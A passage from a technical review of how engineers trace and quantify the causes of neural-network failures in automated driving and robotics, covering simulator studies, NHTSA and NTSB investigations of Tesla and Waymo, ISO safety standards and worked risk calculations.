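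In one Apollo accident, the controller's messages changed at 7.1 seconds, the planner's at 7.0 and the prediction module's at 4.5, so ROCAS selected the prediction module. Apollo treated any vehicle slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary, and the car it hit was moving at 0.98 m/s. The accident no longer happened when ROCAS either raised the other car's speed to 1.2 m/s or lowered the threshold to 0.5 m/s. ROCAS's three-second limit on the gap between linked changes could easily have led to a different answer. If the prediction module's messages had changed at 3.9 seconds, 3.1 seconds before the planner's, ROCAS would have selected the planner.

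Feng and colleagues collected 184 cases from earlier studies and kept the 144 that a situation on the road could trigger and that led to a collision or emergency stop. They sorted these into 12 types and reported one result per type.

| Module where the trouble began | Accidents | Types | Types with a misconfiguration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction | 41 | 2 | 2 |
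| Planning | 89 | 6 | 6 |

By this measure, only about a tenth of the accidents began in perception. The share on real roads could be very different, because the cases came from programs that search simulators for accidents, and three of the 12 types account for 116 of the cases.

Even some of the 14 perception accidents probably had other causes. In one of the two accident types without a misconfiguration, other vehicles hit the car from the side or rear while it stood still. In the other, the car ran into kerbs or plants when there was no route to its destination. Feng and colleagues attribute both types to missing features, such as a way of handling impossible routes. But ROCAS had selected the perception module for both, so an engineer who stopped at that step would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

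Narrowing the search to one module saves time. Without this step, ROCAS found no misconfiguration within 12 hours. The planner, for example, has 222 settings, a fifth of Apollo's total. The researchers report an average reduction of 85.8% in the number of settings to search, but that average covers four modules, including the controller, which has few settings and was not the source of any accident type. Without the controller, the average is about 83%.

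### When a new setting hides the fault

Preventing an accident by changing a setting does not prove that the original setting was wrong. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different direction. ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car would also ignore a red light that did apply to it if the network's estimate were 0.8.

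To check for such side effects, Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes. The cars completed more of their journeys than with the old settings. However, these scenes closely resemble the accidents, so they are a weak test of how the car behaves elsewhere. The researchers say that ROCAS can help fine-tune settings but does not fix them, and that a person still has to read the code to understand the accident.

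One collision with a truck on a wet road shows why. ROCAS prevented it by increasing the safety margin that Apollo's planner adds when checking for overlap with other vehicles from 0.1 to 1.0. The researchers read the code and found that the planner used a truck's direction of motion as its heading. This truck was skidding, so the two differed, and the planner failed to detect that part of the truck was in the car's path. The car hit the truck at 10 km/h with the original code, but stopped and waited after the researchers changed the code to use the truck's actual heading. A wider margin would have hidden the error and might have made the car stop unnecessarily for vehicles at a safe distance.

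ROCAS works without the weights of any DNN, but it needs access to the messages between modules and control over the settings. A company that buys only the perception network may have both, because it builds the rest of the car's software itself. An outside investigator usually has neither. In an end-to-end system, where a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, ROCAS can identify the red truck but cannot trace the error to a module.

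### A robot arm that misplaces boxes

Humeniuk and Reid (2024), in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, separated vision failures from other failures in a simulated robot. The robot's arm had to move three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A DNN located each box in a camera image, and the controller moved the arm accordingly. One version of the arm used suction to lift the boxes, and the other used a two-finger gripper.

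A test failed if a box ended up turned by more than five degrees or lying more than half its size away from its target. The researchers called a failure "soft" if the DNN's prediction was off by more than one centimetre for the box's centre or five degrees for its angle, and "hard" if the prediction was within those limits but the robot failed anyway.

| Result | Suction | Two-finger gripper |
|---|---|---|
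| Failed after an inaccurate prediction (soft) | 1,292 | 21 |
| Failed after an acceptable prediction (hard) | 34 | 40 |
| Succeeded despite an inaccurate prediction | 71 | 145 |

With suction, 97% of the failures were soft, whereas 66% were hard with the two-finger gripper. Clustering the failing images would therefore have been a sensible start for the suction robot but would have missed most of the gripper robot's problems. The contrast also appears in the randomly generated tests alone, where 96% of failures were soft with suction and 67% were hard with the gripper, so it is not explained by the search that produced half of the tests and favoured inaccurate predictions.

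The last row shows that a prediction error may have little effect on whether the robot completes the task. In tests where the prediction was inaccurate, the robot completed the task 87% of the time with the two-finger gripper and 5% of the time with suction. The counts show only whether an error exceeded the limit, so the errors may have been larger in the suction tests.

The researchers then trained the DNNs further on images from the failed tests and from tests that succeeded despite an inaccurate prediction, and repeated all these tests. Only two failures remained for each robot. As expected, the soft failures disappeared, but so did at least 32 of the 34 hard failures with suction and 38 of the 40 with the gripper. If better predictions prevented these failures, the DNN had contributed to them even though its original predictions counted as acceptable.

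This is possible because errors add up along the chain. Suppose the DNN misjudges the angle of a box by four degrees, which is acceptable, and the arm turns the box by another two degrees while putting it down. The total error is six degrees, and the test fails. If retraining reduces the DNN's error to one degree, the test passes with the same arm. The engineers who worked on the robots drew a similar conclusion and recommended stricter accuracy requirements for the gripper's vision.

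Some of the hard failures may also have disappeared by chance, because the simulator does not always produce the same result. Rerunning those cases with the original DNN would show how many. Giving the controller the true positions, which the simulator records, would test the DNN's contribution more directly. Any failures that remained would have to come from the rest of the system.

The four remaining failures occurred either because the arm shook before it put down a box or because the boxes were too close together for the gripper to fit between them. The engineers suggested a short pause before placing a box and a faster conveyor belt to spread the boxes out. More vision training would not have led to either idea. The simulation could not reveal errors from a badly calibrated camera, because it converted image positions into positions in the room perfectly.

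### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

After a crash on a public road, investigators cannot simply rerun the scene with one stage corrected. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in the first phase, which it closed in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then opened a second phase covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

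FSD perceives the road only through cameras, which work less well in glare, fog or dust. Separate software is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects a defect in this software, not in the detection of other vehicles. But in additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, the driver received no timely warning and FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

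These crashes could have at least three causes: the glare, the missed vehicle and the missing warning. A better warning might prevent a crash even without better vehicle detection, provided the driver reacts in time. That reaction may depend on the warning's design. According to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked for the evidence behind that decision.

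Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024. The company's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. ROCAS tests a similar kind of counterfactual by rerunning an accident with a different setting, but Tesla's finding is much less certain. It comes from the manufacturer, and an effect on a crash could mean anything from an earlier warning to no collision. The other six crashes may still have had the same cause, because the update may have been too weak to help.

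Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. For example, if Tesla had no consistent label for glare, a search for "glare" would miss some of the crashes in which it played a part. The nine crashes may therefore not be representative of all the relevant crashes.

The letter of July 2026 shows how much information an outside investigator needs. In 24 requests, NHTSA asked for the software version, logs and video of each crash, the path the car had planned, and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asked for the number of correct and incorrect decisions by the software that detects poor visibility, the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, and the miles Teslas had driven each month with and without FSD. Without such figures,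 an investigator can't estimate the risk from nine crashes, just as a tester can't estimate an error rate from a folder of failing images.

NHTSA can demand this information by law, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Tesla's original deadline was 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for the crash data. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that the investigation was still under way in October.

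### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

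The remote assistant's answer was wrong, and the car would presumably have waited if the answer had been "Yes". But the car would not have needed to ask if its own software had recognised the signals with enough confidence, so correcting either stage would probably have prevented the violation. To find out why the assistant answered wrongly, an analyst would need to see the video the assistant saw, because a blurred or delayed picture would mean that the car or the connection was partly at fault.

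The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. These events are alike only in their outcome, just as images in a cluster are alike only in their appearance. A car that never recognises the bus needs a different remedy from one that stops and then receives bad advice.

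Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB later began looking into another pass in Austin, on 25 March. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the investigation of the January event as ongoing, so the agency's account of it is preliminary.

### Data that outsiders cannot get

Investigators often first ask whether the automated system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly said that FSD was driving while they slept. According to Digital Trends, that statement was the main evidence that FSD was active, and investigators had not confirmed it. The car's logs could show whether FSD was active.

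Such logs don't always exist. After two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, the NTSB found that no federal rule required carmakers to record crash data for such systems. If a car has not recorded what its software detected, nobody can later determine whether the software missed an obstacle or detected it and failed to brake.

Severe crashes can also destroy the evidence. In a 2026 letter about Tesla's safety figures, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company receives no automatic report if a crash disables the car's communication system. The missing cases would be among the worst, and an analysis of the remaining data could underestimate how dangerous a condition is.

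Reports may also arrive late. Tesla did not report the fatal November 2023 crash covered by the visibility investigation until June 2024, and it started work on its update the next day. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports of crashes from several months or more earlier and was opening an audit. Such delays matter for root-cause analysis because the company may have changed the software in the meantime.

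Researchers and journalists have even less information than the agencies. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers in the visibility investigation is entirely confidential, so it has no public version. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes from redacted federal records. The records list Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, or FSD as engaged, which establishes that the software was in use but not that it caused the crashes.

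## From a named cause to a risk estimate

Suppose engineers have established that low sun causes the neural network that processes a car's camera images to miss pedestrians, and that the rest of the system does not always compensate. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often the car drives in low sun, how often the network then fails, and how badly people could be hurt. A condition in which the network almost always fails may hardly matter if a car encounters it once in its lifetime, but a moderate failure rate on ordinary evenings could be unacceptable.

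### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. NHTSA did this for a generic lane-centering system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved can hardly avoid the harm.

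The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A fifth possible result, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough. In the lookup table that NHTSA reproduces from the standard, the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers, provided none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and any lower total gives QM.

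In one of NHTSA's examples, a car leaves a divided highway at more than 100 km/h because the system steers too little and the driver is not paying attention. The analysts rated this S3, C3 and E4, which together give ASIL D. They chose E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time on such roads at such speeds. They repeated this for other driving situations and kept the highest ASIL for each hazard.

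The three ratings do not include the network's failure rate. Exposure measures how common a driving situation is, and the ASIL determines how thoroughly developers must guard against a malfunction in that situation. If low sun accounts for 2% of driving time, it falls into E3, which the standard's guidance puts at 1% to 10%. With S3 and C3, the result is ASIL C, and cutting the failure rate in low sun from 30% to 3% through retraining would not change it. NHTSA also left perception failures and poor lighting out of its analysis because they do not result from malfunctioning electronics.

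### Acceptance criteria and ISO/PAS 8800

The failure rate matters under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of collisions per million hours of driving. Patel and Jung describe this criterion as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. Engineers use a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a collision, to argue that the car meets the criterion. They can also derive performance targets for single parts, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians the camera network misses. They then evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions and whether the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, meets the criterion.

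A network that meets its target on average may miss it under a triggering condition. In Patel and Jung's experiment on the nuScenes driving data, 19% of car detections were wrong at near distance and 51% at far distance. They conclude that a network that meets a target under one condition must be tested under another before that result can count as evidence there. Their detector could reject uncertain detections to reduce the share that were wrong. But when a rejection threshold chosen under one condition kept that share within a 1% limit under another, it also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. They therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

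An average error can also hide differences in severity. When a network plans a car's path, two disturbances may cause the same average error even though one produces mostly small deviations and the other a few large ones. *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes a noise limit for each driving scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures. A single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios.

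ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), deals with AI separately. It covers risks from insufficient outputs of AI systems, systematic errors and hardware faults. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover DNNs in detail. It has clauses on cause-and-effect chains, classes of root cause, safety analysis based on test results and the evaluation of risks in the field.

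According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers of an AI system that meets its safety requirements only for some inputs to report this to the team developing the surrounding system. A finding that the network fails in low sun would therefore reach the people who can add a second sensor or restrict when the system may drive. A discovered weakness can also lead to a new requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found during operation as one source from which developers should derive AI safety requirements.

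*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has completed this step for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver. Without it, engineers could measure a 30% failure rate precisely and have no limit to compare it with. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

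### Ratings based on judgement

In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues applied the ISO 26262 scales to general limitations of DNNs in driving perception. They combined this with the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, in which analysts rate the impact and feasibility of an attack.

| DNN limitation | Safety hazard | Example of a threat | Highest security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
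| Poor generalisation | Missed objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Slow computation | Late braking or steering | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium |
| Lack of explainability | Hidden failure modes | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | Wrong manoeuvres for false obstacles | Someone inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
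| Lack of robustness | Misclassification of altered inputs | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

The researchers acknowledge that assigning these risk levels is inherently subjective. They relied on their own judgement, without incident data or a check by several experts. A different judgement can easily change the outcome, because one step on any scale usually moves the ASIL by one level. For example, two analysts who agree on S3 and C3 but disagree about whether exposure is E3 or E4 will arrive at ASIL C and ASIL D respectively.

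The controllability rating that Pavlitska and colleagues gave false obstacles may be too low for Level 4 cars. Their analysis covers cars of automation levels 3 and 4. They rated altered inputs C3 because a Level 4 car cannot fall back on a driver. They rated false obstacles C2 because the driver may regain control, although a Level 4 car cannot rely on a driver in that case either. NHTSA used C3 for every Level 4 and Level 5 hazard. With C3, the ASIL for false obstacles in a Level 4 car could be one level higher.

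Exposure is even harder to rate for limitations this broad, because nobody can measure the share of driving time during which a network "lacks generalisation". When a root-cause analysis ends in a specific triggering condition, engineers can replace some of these judgements with measurements, such as how often a car drives in low sun.

### A calculation for low sun

Assume that low sun occurs in 2% of situations, that the network fails in 30% of those, and that 10% of these failures become hazardous. Then

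P(hazard) = P(low sun) × P(failure, given low sun) × P(hazard, given a failure in low sun)
= 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0006,

or 0.06% of situations. If the network would fail in 5% of the same situations without low sun, then removing the glare would prevent only 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.05%. The remaining 0.01% has other causes.

The result is proportional to each factor. In the table, the exposure range is an assumption, and the other ranges are 95% confidence intervals for small but realistic samples.

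| Uncertain factor | Range | Hazardous situations |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1% to 4% | 0.03% to 0.12% |
| Failure rate (30 of 100 images) | 22% to 40% | 0.04% to 0.08% |
| Chance of a hazard (3 of 30 simulated failures) | 3.5% to 26% | 0.02% to 0.15% |
| All three at their extremes | | 0.008% to 0.41% |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about 50, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough 95% range is 0.02% to 0.2%. Testing more images would barely narrow this range, because the failure rate is already the most precisely known factor. Simulating more failures to see which become hazardous would narrow it most.

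Estimates for other systems are a poor substitute for that last factor. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that 19.9% of severe perception errors can become failures of the whole vehicle in highway driving. Using this figure instead of 10% would double the result to 0.12%. But the model assumes that the network misses objects equally often at every speed, and a pedestrian on a street in the evening is a different situation from a car on a highway.

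The factors can also depend on each other. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) points out that especially hazardous surroundings may be especially hard for a car to perceive. Suppose half of the low-sun situations are on busy streets, where the network fails 50% of the time and 18% of failures become hazardous. On quiet streets, the figures are 10% and 2%. The plain averages are still 30% and 10%, but the true result is

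0.02 × (0.5 × 0.50 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.092%,

about half as much again. The engineers would get the right answer if they measured the chance of a hazard on a representative sample of failures, because most of those come from busy streets.

A percentage of situations also means little until the engineers define a situation. If a situation is one approach to a pedestrian crossing and the car makes ten approaches an hour, 0.06% means one hazardous failure in about 167 hours. If a situation is a single video frame and the camera records ten frames a second, 0.06% means almost 22 hazardous failures an hour.

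### Why cluster size is not exposure

The size of a cluster of failing images depends on how many test images show the condition it represents, so the largest cluster is not necessarily the largest risk. Developers often add difficult scenes to a test set deliberately, and simulators can produce any mix of conditions. The researchers who tested SAFE, for example, assumed that all unsafe head angles were equally common in the test set, whereas real drivers mostly look at the road.

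Consider a made-up test set of 3,000 driver images.

| Condition | Test images | Failing images | Share of driving | Failures per 10,000 situations on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly turned head | 300 | 90 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Low sun on the face | 30 | 9 | 5% | 150 |

The failure rate is 30% in both rows. The low-sun cluster is a tenth the size of the turned-head cluster but represents ten times as many failures on the road. Engineers can correct for the difference between the test set and real driving by multiplying the number of failing images in each cluster by the condition's share of driving divided by its share of the test set. This weight is 0.5% / 10% = 0.05 for turned heads and 5% / 1% = 5 for low sun. A large weight magnifies chance errors. The test set has only 30 low-sun images, so the 95% interval for their failure rate is 17% to 48% even before weighting.

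The share of driving has to come from another source, such as recordings of ordinary trips or weather and traffic records. Failing images alone cannot provide it, however many there are.

### Counting tests and video frames

If a network's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

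After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a network with a higher rate would pass all of them less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation, three divided by the number of tests, the rule of three.

Successive video frames are not independent tests. If glare hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide the same pedestrian half a second later. Suppose the 3,000 tests are frames from 75 recordings with 40 frames each. A standard formula for the number of independent tests they are worth is

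*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of frames per recording and *ρ* is the correlation between failures in the same recording. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 frames are worth about 612 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 146 tests, and the bound is 2%. If no frame failed, the engineers also have no failures from which to estimate the correlation. Counting each recording as one test is the cautious choice and gives a bound of about 4%.

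Almost every result in Patel and Jung's study depended on whether they counted frames or recordings. When they counted frames, 168 of 240 tests showed whether the detector met the limit under a new condition, but only 5 did when they counted recordings. For a limit of 1%, they needed at least 299 independent recordings to choose a rejection threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150, of which only 24 show rain in daylight. A detector that made no mistakes in those 24 could still have a failure rate of almost 12% in rain.

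Dependence between frames also distorts clusters of failures. Sixty nearly identical failing frames from one drive will form a tight cluster, but they record a single event.

### Safety cases built on failure conditions

Recent work has begun to put failure rates for named conditions into safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, estimates how often a component succeeds in each, and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. The table shows the results for an object detector on the BDD100K driving images.

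| Situation | People in the images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for only 17 of the 8,549 missed people, so it hardly affects the overall rate. Herd and colleagues use it as an example of a situation that needs more testing because the detector's performance appears adequate but uncertain. This description doesn't fit their data. If the 22 people are independent observations, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 10% to 43%, well below 65%. They may come from only a few images, in which case the interval should be wider.

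Where data is scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The foggy night images contained one truck, which the detector missed. The method starts with an assumed success rate of 50%, weighted as two observations, so the estimated success rate after the miss is 33%. Herd and colleagues report this with a high uncertainty value. A safety engineer who copied only the 33% would be relying almost entirely on the assumption.

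Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a complete list of situations and a constant failure rate within each. It also treats all misses within a situation as interchangeable, although missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one, and misses may be more common among people in dark clothing. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer observations.

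Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, carried the calculation through to a crash rate. Their program learned ten groups of conditions from BDD100K images and the errors of an object detector. They excluded two groups from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. For the other eight, they weighted each group's failure rate by its share of the images, which gave 23.2% overall. They assumed that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, it moves 1.1 metres per frame, so the chance per frame is 1.1 / 500, or 0.0022. They also assumed that every miss causes a crash:

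0.232 × 0.0022 × 1 = 0.00051 per frame.

Taken literally, this means a crash every three and a quarter minutes. The assumption that every miss causes a crash is deliberately pessimistic, because in the paper's scenario the car hits the stopped vehicle only after 14 consecutive misses. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.232^14, or about one in 770 million. If a miss in one frame always continued through the next 13, the chance would be 23.2%. The true value depends on how long misses last, which single images cannot show.

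The exposure figure is probably too optimistic because it counts each stopped car as if it were in view for a single frame. If the car is visible for the last 50 metres of every 500, it appears in 10% of the frames rather than 0.22%. Salvi and colleagues expected their calculated figure to be an upper limit on the share of hazardous misses in new images from the permitted conditions. When they tested monitoring methods on such images, the share was about 0.5%, roughly ten times that figure.

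The weights are also valid only if the mix of conditions in BDD100K matches the roads where the car will drive. Excluding dangerous conditions reduces the risk only if the car recognises them in time. Salvi and colleagues assume that a separate monitor does this, so the calculation should include the monitor's failure rate.

### Causes nobody has seen yet

A sum over known conditions leaves out the risk from conditions nobody has found. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for this risk. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of a sample made up of elements that appear exactly once. If 12 of 500 failures have causes that occurred only once, the estimate is that about 2.4% of future failures will come from causes not yet seen.

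Each failure in the sample can stand in for the next one. If engineers set aside one of the 500 failures, its cause will be missing from the other 499 only if it occurred once in the whole sample, which is true of 12 failures, or 2.4%. This estimate is a share of failures, not of situations. If the network fails in 1% of situations, failures from unseen causes occur in about 0.024% of situations, or one in 4,200.

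The estimate is uncertain at this sample size. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61 / *n*, where *n* is the number of failures. For 500 failures, that is a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error is smaller for most distributions of causes, but engineers do not know which distribution they have.

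The failures must also be independent and come from conditions like those on the road. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reweight tests when their mix of conditions differs from the mix on the road, much like the weights for turned heads and low sun. The ratio between the two mixes must be known and have a fixed upper limit. If the test set contains no snow, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

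Li and colleagues mainly address another problem. Developers who check such an estimate after every test tend to stop when luck makes the risk look low. The solution treats testing as a series of bets. In a simplified version, testers start with a capital of 1 and bet that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next test is below 10%. They multiply the capital by 1.1 after each test without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each test with one. Once the capital reaches 20, they can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, regardless of how often they checked. This takes 32 tests if nothing new appears, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. Each new kind of failure adds about 25 tests.

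Real systems can require far more data. Li and colleagues tried the full method on recorded sessions of AI coding agents that contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. They have not tested the method on perception networks, which may have fewer or more causes of failure.

Conditions that engineers have seen only a few times are a related problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 50, fog at dawn or dusk would count as a blind spot because the dataset includes only 22 people in that condition.

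All these estimates require someone to sort the failures by cause. The Good–Turing estimate depends on causes that occur exactly once, and density-based clustering removes them. With SAFE's settings, a cause with a single failing image ends up as noise or in another cause's cluster. If engineers count only the clusters, no cause occurs exactly once, and the estimate for unseen causes is zero. If they count every noise image as a separate cause, and 100 of the 500 failures are noise, the estimate is 20%. To get a usable figure, they have to look through the noise images and decide which ones share a cause.

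## Retraining and other countermeasures as a check on the diagnosis

If a network that estimates head position fails because the eyes are hidden, training it on more pictures in which the eyes are hidden should reduce those failures and leave failures with other causes roughly unchanged. Engineers can test this when they retrain the network, which they usually want to do anyway. But almost any extra training images make a weak network more accurate, so a drop in failures supports the diagnosis only if it is larger than the drop from adding randomly chosen images.

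### How SAFE chooses new training images

The engineers first collect a set of new, unlabelled images, called the improvement set. For the head-position network, Attaoui and colleagues generated 4,103 images with the simulator. Labelling photographs by hand is expensive, so SAFE selects only the new images that most resemble the failures it has already clustered. It assigns each one to the cluster with the nearest core point, which is an image in a dense part of the cluster.

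The number of images to label is

*N* = *T* × *s* × (1 − *A*),

where *T* is the size of the test set, *A* is the network's accuracy on it, and *s* is a selection factor that the researchers set to 0.3. For head position, this gives 2,825 × 0.3 × 0.5593, or 474 images. The published results list 438.

SAFE draws these images from each cluster in proportion to the number of new images the cluster received, choosing those closest to a core point. A cluster that received 200 of the 4,103 images contributes 23, and one that received 20 contributes two. The network therefore gets little extra training on a condition that is rare in the improvement set, even if it fails on that condition every time. HUDD avoids this by duplicating images from small clusters.

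Finally, SAFE retrains the network on the selected images together with the original training set, which should prevent it from getting worse on images it already handles well.

### Most of the gain comes without the clusters

Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD and with random selection from the improvement set. They retrained each network ten times with each method.

| Network | Accuracy before | SAFE | HUDD | Random images |
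|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.74% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eye openness (drowsiness) | 88.03% | 96.29% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 69.58% | 68.13% | 66.30% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 79.17% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.47% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.14% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

SAFE did best on all six networks, and its lead over random selection was always statistically significant. But retraining on random images achieved 84% of SAFE's gain for facial landmarks, 87% for head position, 94% for traffic signs and 96% for eyeglasses. Of the 1,580 head-position failures, SAFE's retraining removed about 720 and random retraining about 630, so the clusters account for at most about 90 of the removed failures. The evidence for the clusters is stronger for eye openness, where random images achieved only half of SAFE's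 gain, and for gaze direction, where they achieved none.

Even the remaining lead may be partly due to SAFE training on more distinct images, because the researchers duplicated images to bring the random sets up to size. They also tried retraining on a random selection of new images on which the network failed. This did no better than ordinary random selection for four of the six networks, so training on failures is not enough by itself.

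The large gain from random images may be a clue to the cause of the errors. For head position and facial landmarks, the improvement set used two face models that were in neither the training set nor the test set, so random images exposed the network to new faces as well as new angles. If the unfamiliar test face contributed to most failures, which no cluster could have revealed, this would explain why any selection of images helped so much. Engineers could check by instead adding the same number of random images of the six original faces. If accuracy rose much less, the variety of faces would be the better explanation.

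### Measuring the gain on the same test set

SAFE selects new training images because they resemble particular test images, and the researchers then measure accuracy on that same test set. None of the new images is itself a test image, so the retrained network cannot simply have memorised the answers. But if the test set happens to contain unusually many heads tilted to one side, SAFE will select more of those, and accuracy will rise by more than it would on the road. Random selection has no such advantage, so reusing the test set favours SAFE in the comparison meant to show the value of the clusters. SAFE's lead of 3.3 percentage points for head position could shrink or disappear on new images.

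Attaoui and colleagues defend their choice by assuming that the test set represents real-world scenarios. They note that SAFE leaves out images whose causes of failure do not occur in the test set, since those images would not improve the score. However, such images might be the most useful on the road.

Reuse distorts the results even more when engineers look at one cluster at a time. Suppose 100 similar test images each have a 60% chance of failing each time developers train the network. About 60 fail the first time and form a cluster, whose failure rate is 100% by definition. If the developers retrain the network without improving it, only about 36 of those 60 fail again. The cluster's failure rate has dropped by 40 percentage points, but about 24 of the other 40 images now fail, so the total is still about 60. Engineers can avoid this error by measuring the failure rate on new images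 that show the suspected condition, whether or not the original network failed on them.

Some researchers do keep the data separate. *HiBug2* uses one set of images to find error slices, a second to select training data for the worst slices, and a third to measure the result. It outperformed random selection on all three tasks tested, even where random data hardly helped. This result is better evidence that the slices were useful, although the gains were measured for each task as a whole. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* separates the data only partly. It selects retraining images from the test set, removes them, and compares the old and new networks on the rest.

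### SEDE's larger lead over random images

SEDE describes each cluster as a range of simulator settings, so it can generate new training images within those ranges. Fahmy and colleagues generated 50 images per cluster. They added all the real photographs from the original training data but only 5% of the original simulated images, because too many simulated faces could teach the network features that real faces lack. The table gives accuracy on real photographs, averaged over ten repetitions.

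| Network (simulator) | Before | SEDE | HUDD | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks (IEE-Faces) | 80.06% | 86.14% | 79.94% | 77.41% |
| Head position (IEE-Faces) | 51.65% | 56.15% | 45.80% | 44.33% |
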